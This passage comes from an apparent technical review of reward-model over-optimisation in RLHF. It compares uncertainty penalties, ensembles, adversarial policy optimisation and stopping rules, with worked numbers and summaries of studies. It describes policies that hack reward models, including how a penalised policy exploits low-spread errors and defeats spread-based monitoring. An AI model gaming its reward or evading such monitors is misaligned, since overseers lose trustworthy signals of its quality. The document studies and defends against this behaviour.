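| Standard deviation of noise | Stops that were correct | Bad runs caught | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 89% | 7% |
| 0.12 | 81% | 70% | 14% |

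The rule is also slow. With an evaluation after every 15% of training, the second evaluation after the peak comes 15% to 30% of the run too late. Evaluating every 5% shortens the delay to between 5% and 10% but requires three times as many evaluations. Posterior spread would be useful if it detected the peak sooner or reduced the number of evaluations needed, even with a somewhat higher error rate. *EvalStop* did not include a rule based on reward uncertainty, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues say the main missing check is a replay on real training records.

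### Detectors with measured error rates

Researchers can test best-of-n sampling without training runs by scoring one pool of responses and calculating what selection would return at every n. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, did this with 32 responses per prompt from four language models, on tasks whose answers a program can check. Among 65 combinations of task and reward model, they found few in which accuracy fell as n grew, and all of those involved writing code.

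Their warning signal is the average accuracy of the top-scoring responses to each prompt minus the average accuracy of all responses. A negative value means that the responses the reward model scores highest are less accurate on average than randomly chosen ones. They measured the signal on half of the data, used it to decide whether to limit n, and checked the decision on the other half. The signal reliably predicted where a limit would help, but only about as well as the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking responses did. No one has yet compared posterior spread with a simple baseline in this way. Unlike posterior spread, their signal also requires correct answers for some of the responses.

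Most combinations of task and reward model in this study did not fail even at the largest n available, so an alarm triggered whenever the selected responses became more uncertain could have been wrong most of the time. A reward model can also fail despite ranking most pairs correctly. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, where errors were largest for the worst responses, the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly and selection still reduced quality.

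Other recent work measures detection, but not with reward uncertainty. *RH-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for language models that judge whether a response exploits its reward. Its main measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hacked response gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the three best models reached 0.96. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, reached 0.82 and wrongly flagged 35% of normal responses at the standard threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble, but the ensemble estimates long-run value in grid worlds and simulated control tasks, not the reward of a text.

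*RH-Detect* also warns that pooled results can mislead, and this applies to tests of posterior spread. Its examples come from several sources, and a detector can score well on the whole collection by recognising which source an example came from, so the benchmark also reports an average over sources. Pooling responses from different training steps can cause the same problem. Suppose a test combines equal numbers of responses from early and late in a run, that 10% of the early ones and 90% of the late ones are hacked, and that every late response has a larger spread than every early one. If the spread is pure noise within each stage, the area under the curve is 0.5 for each stage but 0.90 for the combined test.

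## Acting on the signal during training

Researchers have mostly used reward uncertainty to change training rather than to warn of over-optimisation. The usual method subtracts a penalty from uncertain rewards, so the policy gains less from a high score that the comparisons barely support. Policies trained this way have often performed better. This improvement alone doesn't show that the uncertainty identifies the wrong scores, because anything that holds back an over-optimising policy can improve it.

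### Three penalties

Let m be the posterior mean of a response's reward and v its variance. The common penalties replace the reward with one of these:

standard deviation penalty: m − k√v

variance penalty: m − kv

ensemble minimum: the lowest score from any member

Here k sets the strength of the penalty. Yang and colleagues tried the standard deviation and variance penalties with Laplace-LoRA, and Coste and colleagues tried the variance penalty and the minimum score with ensembles. The minimum has no k to tune, but it becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

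The variance penalty falls more heavily on the most uncertain responses than the standard deviation penalty does. Suppose one response has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With k = 1, the standard deviation penalty gives both a score of 1.5, while the variance penalty gives them 1.75 and 0.75. The variance penalty also depends on the units of reward. If every score doubles, the variance quadruples, so k has to halve to keep the same balance between the mean and the penalty.

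A penalty only roughly approximates the shrinkage in a correct posterior mean, because the right penalty strength grows with the score. In the mixed pool of precise and noisy candidates, a noisy score of 4 has the same expected quality as a precise score of 1. Subtracting k error standard deviations from each raw score makes the two equal when k = 2. A noisy score of 2 has the same expected quality as a precise score of 0.5, but k = 1 makes those two equal. A k that works for ordinary responses is therefore too weak for the extreme ones that optimisation finds.

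The penalty's effect also depends on which spread it uses. In the toy embedding with directness, format and topic, penalising the spread of each reward lowers both candidate answers' scores equally. With k = 1, penalising the spread of the difference in reward from the reference response lowers the direct prose answer's score by 0.22 and the list's by 2.00.

### A coefficient from a robust objective

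Hahami and colleagues derive a value for k by imagining an adversary who picks a distribution Q for the reward, aiming to make its average as low as possible. The adversary pays for moving away from the posterior p, so the effective reward of a response is

minimum over Q of: average of r under Q + β × KL(Q, p)

where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty in policy training. For a normal posterior, suppose the adversary lowers the mean by δ and leaves the variance at v. The KL divergence is then δ²/(2v), and the effective reward is

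m − δ + βδ²/(2v)

This is lowest at δ = v/β, which gives

m − v/(2β)

The Q that gives the lowest effective reward is always proportional to p(r) × exp(−r/β). When p is normal, this Q is p shifted down by v/β, so changing its shape would not lower the effective reward further. For any p, the effective reward is −β times the logarithm of the average of exp(−r/β) under p.

For a normal posterior, the result is the variance penalty with k = 1/(2β). The effective reward approaches the mean as β grows. As β approaches zero, the general formula approaches the lowest reward that p allows, which for an ensemble is the lowest reward any member gives.

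A similar calculation, averaging exp(r/β) over the posterior, rewards uncertainty instead. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by this factor. Suppose β = 1, one response has a reward of exactly 0, and another has a reward equally likely to be 2 or −2. The certain response has a factor of 1. The uncertain one has an average factor of (7.39 + 0.14)/2 = 3.76, so its probability grows 3.76 times as much. Its effective reward is about 1.3, although its mean reward is 0, while the robust objective would give it −1.3. For a normal posterior with mean m and variance v, this averaging gives an effective reward of m + v/(2β).

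Bayes' theorem alone implies neither a bonus nor a penalty for uncertainty. If the policy maximises its average reward under the posterior minus the KL penalty, only the posterior mean m matters and the variance has no effect. The bonus comes from exponentiating the reward before averaging over the posterior, and the penalty comes from the imagined adversary. The case for an uncertainty penalty therefore depends on m being unreliable.

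The derived coefficient can be very large. With β = 0.1 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 1.25, and the adversary has moved the mean down by five standard deviations. Coste and colleagues ran PPO with β = 0.01 and a variance coefficient of 0.1, whereas the derived coefficient would be 50. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the policy's for simplicity, but acknowledge that the two can differ. They also suggest that a tuned k may compensate for poor calibration.

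The normal formula can also be too pessimistic when the posterior isn't normal. For the response worth 2 or −2, with β = 0.5, it gives −4, which is lower than either possible reward, while the exact formula gives −1.65. The paper is purely theoretical, so it remains an open question whether 1/(2β) trains better policies than a tuned value.

### One pessimistic reward function for the whole policy

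An uncertainty penalty on each response assumes the worst about every response separately, but there may be no single reward function that scores them all that low. Suppose the weight on formality is uncertain, and one response is more formal than the reference and another less. The penalty lowers both scores, although any error in the weight that overrates one response must underrate the other.

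Zhang and colleagues instead look for the one reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole. Their method, adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), has a max-min objective. It seeks the policy with the highest average reward relative to a set of reference responses, minus the KL penalty, when the reward model's head weights take the values that make this average lowest. The weights must stay within a region around their fitted values w, and a constant b sets the region's size. With g for the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses, the worst-case average is

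w·g − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

where M is the matrix of summed embeddings from their confidence width. A penalty on each response would apply the square root to each embedding difference first and then average. The length of an average vector is never greater than the average length of the vectors, which is how Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective is the less pessimistic of the two.

The max-min penalty lowers the average reward by less than a per-response penalty of the same strength, unless the responses fully share their errors. For a batch of 200 responses with a spread of 2 each, a per-response penalty of strength 1 takes 2 from the average reward. The max-min penalty also takes 2 if the errors are fully shared, but only about 0.14 if they are independent. It therefore falls mainly on tricks that the policy uses across most prompts. The drawback is that a trick confined to a few prompts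 barely changes g, so it is penalised little until it appears on many more.

### The early experiments, 2023–2024

The first mitigation experiments used policies of at most 7 billion parameters, and most measured success with a learned gold model.

Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five proxies, mostly with 44 million parameters each, to optimise a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. With a quarter of the labels flipped and up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, best-of-n sampling eventually over-optimised when it used the ensemble's mean, but not when it used the minimum or the variance penalty. Ensembles raised the final gold reward over a single proxy by up to about 75% with flipped labels and about 30% with clean ones. These figures include ensembles that used the plain mean, so some of the gain comes from averaging rather than from penalising disagreement.

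In PPO, the variance penalty and the minimum reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it without a notable loss of performance. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially reduced the gold reward.

Yang and colleagues tested a 70-million-parameter proxy with a policy of the same size. They drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and calculated the expected gold reward of the best of n for every n up to 12,500. Without a penalty, the gold reward declined at large n. Both penalties improved results considerably. The variance penalty was perhaps slightly better, and very large values of k harmed the standard deviation penalty more. In their conclusion, Yang and colleagues also claim a benefit in reinforcement learning, but they report no results to support it. Their only reinforcement learning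 curves come from the unpenalised run that ended in repetitive phrases about compliance and integrity.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness in the KL penalty. The penalty on a single response depends on how much its probability has risen, so a bad response that is unlikely under the new policy gets little penalty, or even a bonus. If the policy produces that response and the reward model overrates it, the KL term does not offset the error.

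Zhai and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward: the standard deviation of the scores from five LoRA adapters, which they had trained to differ from one another. On Reddit summaries, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy still over-optimised the adapters' mean score, and adding the penalty eliminated the over-optimisation across four seeds. The penalised policy also reached a higher gold reward at a lower KL divergence than a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. However, its proxy reward was lower, and Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty may discourage good responses too.

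Zhang and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter policies directly, on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people voted when its two verdicts conflicted or it returned a tie. The table gives the share of prompts that AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Opponent of AdvPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0%, 20.0% | 75%, 18% |
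| PPO with reference responses | 35.5%, 25.0% | 55%, 39% |
| Penalty on each response | 36.0%, 24.5% | 67%, 30% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5%, 30.5% | 74%, 17% |

AdvPO was ahead in every comparison, but the reference responses explain much of its lead on summaries. Its 57-point lead over PPO shrinks to 16 points (95% interval −3 to 35) when PPO is also given the reference responses. On dialogue, its lead over PPO with reference responses is 10.5 points (interval about 0 to 21). Each of these two results is borderline, though both favour AdvPO.

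### Results from 2025 and 2026

Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with 8-billion-parameter reward models. GPT-4o-mini judged how often the policy's answers beat GPT-4o's. The table shows each method's highest win rate and the training step at which it occurred.

| Reward used in training | Highest win rate | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley-Terry model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five models | 47.0% | 896 |
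| Mean with variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
| Minimum of five models | 50.3% | 896 |
| Probabilistic model with overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

Of these methods, the ensemble rules are the closest to a penalty on posterior spread. They delayed the peak by 256 steps but hardly changed its height, as slower learning would also do. The overlap penalty raised the peak by 5.6 points over the single model, but overlap does not measure posterior spread. Replacing overlap with the model's own standard deviation gave worse results, and making the overlap penalty five times stronger prevented stable learning.

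Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter policies on rewards from their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model. They did not subtract any measure of spread from the rewards, relying instead on the model's sparse prior to remove spurious features. GPT-4.1 preferred one trained policy to its starting model on 50% of the questions in a chat benchmark, and preferred the starting model on 22%. Two human experts, judging 50 pairs, favoured the trained policy by 51% to 31%. A policy trained on an ordinary reward model might also have beaten the starting model, so this comparison is weak evidence that the Bayesian part helped.

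The paper also reports average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points on eight standard benchmarks, but averaging its columns of scores gives 7.5 and 0.2. Two benchmarks, on trivia and reading comprehension, account for nearly all of the 7.5-point gain.

### Why a better policy does not prove detection

Posterior spread tends to grow as the policy moves away from the reference policy, so penalising it discourages movement, much as a KL penalty does. Limiting movement can by itself raise the final gold reward. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, a policy 50% further from the reference policy than the peak loses a quarter of the maximum gain. A penalty that held the policy at the peak would therefore increase the final gain by a third, even if the spread were uninformative about which scores were wrong.

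Best-of-n sampling rules out part of this explanation, because every rule chooses from the same candidates. But a penalty could still help by weakening selection. For example, adding random noise to the scores would make the best of 12,500 candidates resemble the best of a smaller number, which is an improvement once n is past the point where gold reward peaks. A stricter test would compare the highest gold reward that each rule reaches at any n.

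The PPO results of Coste and colleagues are better evidence that the penalties do more than restrain the policy. With the penalties, preventing over-optimisation took a KL coefficient one-twentieth the size needed with a single proxy reward model. Averaging five models probably contributed to this difference, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of penalising the spread in their scores.

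As a direct control, researchers could shuffle the spreads among responses to the same prompt at each step and train on the resulting penalties. This would preserve the size of the penalties but break their link to individual responses. If the policy did equally well, the spread was not identifying bad scores. None of these experiments appears to include such a control.

### What a penalised policy learns to exploit

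Once the reward includes a penalty, the policy gains most from errors with a low spread. The response discussed earlier has 4 units of a formatting cue and an intended reward of 0. With 10,000 comparisons and a standard deviation penalty of k = 1, its reward changes as follows.

| Source of error | Before penalty | After penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled cue | 2.00 | −0.83 |
| Favoured cue | 2.00 | 1.92 |
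| Missing feature | 4.00 | 3.91 |

The penalty removes the incentive to exploit the entangled cue but barely reduces the incentives to exploit the favoured cue and the missing feature. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, which scales down uncertain rewards in simulated control tasks, states the necessary assumption that the expected size of a reward error stays below some increasing function of the uncertainty. The favoured cue and the missing feature both violate this assumption.

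Penalising the spread also means it can no longer serve as an independent check. In the PPO runs of Coste and colleagues with noisy labels, the ensemble's variance increased about 2.5 times when the policy optimised the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Without a KL term, some over-optimisation still remained under that penalty. Because training with the penalty keeps the spread nearly flat, a flat spread is no longer evidence that the policy has avoided errors.

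Developers could keep a second ensemble out of the reward and use it only for monitoring. This helps only partly if the two ensembles share training comparisons and a pretrained network. Fresh human judgements of the policy's recent responses avoid that problem.

### Stopping, filtering and new labels

Stopping early leaves the reward unchanged and uses the spread only to choose a checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues did this alongside their max-min objective. For PPO they kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, and for AdvPO they also required that uncertainty was not continuously rising. This may have given AdvPO an advantage unrelated to its objective, since the highest proxy reward can be a symptom of over-optimisation. Still, choosing among 15 checkpoints, one for every 100 steps, puts far less pressure on the spread than 1,500 updates that directly reward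 low uncertainty.

Filtering rejects individual responses whose spread is too high. If a filter removes every noisy candidate from the mixed pool and selection then keeps the highest-scoring of the rest, up to 1.8% of the original pool, the average quality is 1.96. This matches selection by exact posterior means and is about twice the 0.99 from raw scores. Real responses will not separate so cleanly into two groups. With four candidates per prompt, this filter would reject all four for one prompt in 16, so it needs a fallback such as drawing again. In reinforcement learning, dropping a flagged response from the update does not discourage the policy from producing similar ones, whereas a penalty does.

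New labels can correct the reward model, which stopping and filtering do not. According to Hahami and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the reward model's uncertainty to send hard cases to a stronger language model judge. A PPO run the size of Zhang and colleagues', with 1,500 steps of 64 responses, produces 96,000 responses. Judging the most uncertain 5% would take 4,800 judgements, which is practical for a language model during training but slow for people. Human labels fit better between rounds of training, when developers can retrain the reward model on them.

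The most useful comparison is between a flagged response and an ordinary response to the same prompt. However, a stronger judge also makes errors, and the policy can learn to exploit them in the cases the judge decides.

Some labels should still go to randomly chosen responses, to catch errors on responses where the spread is low. If judges find no serious overrating in 300 random responses, its true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.
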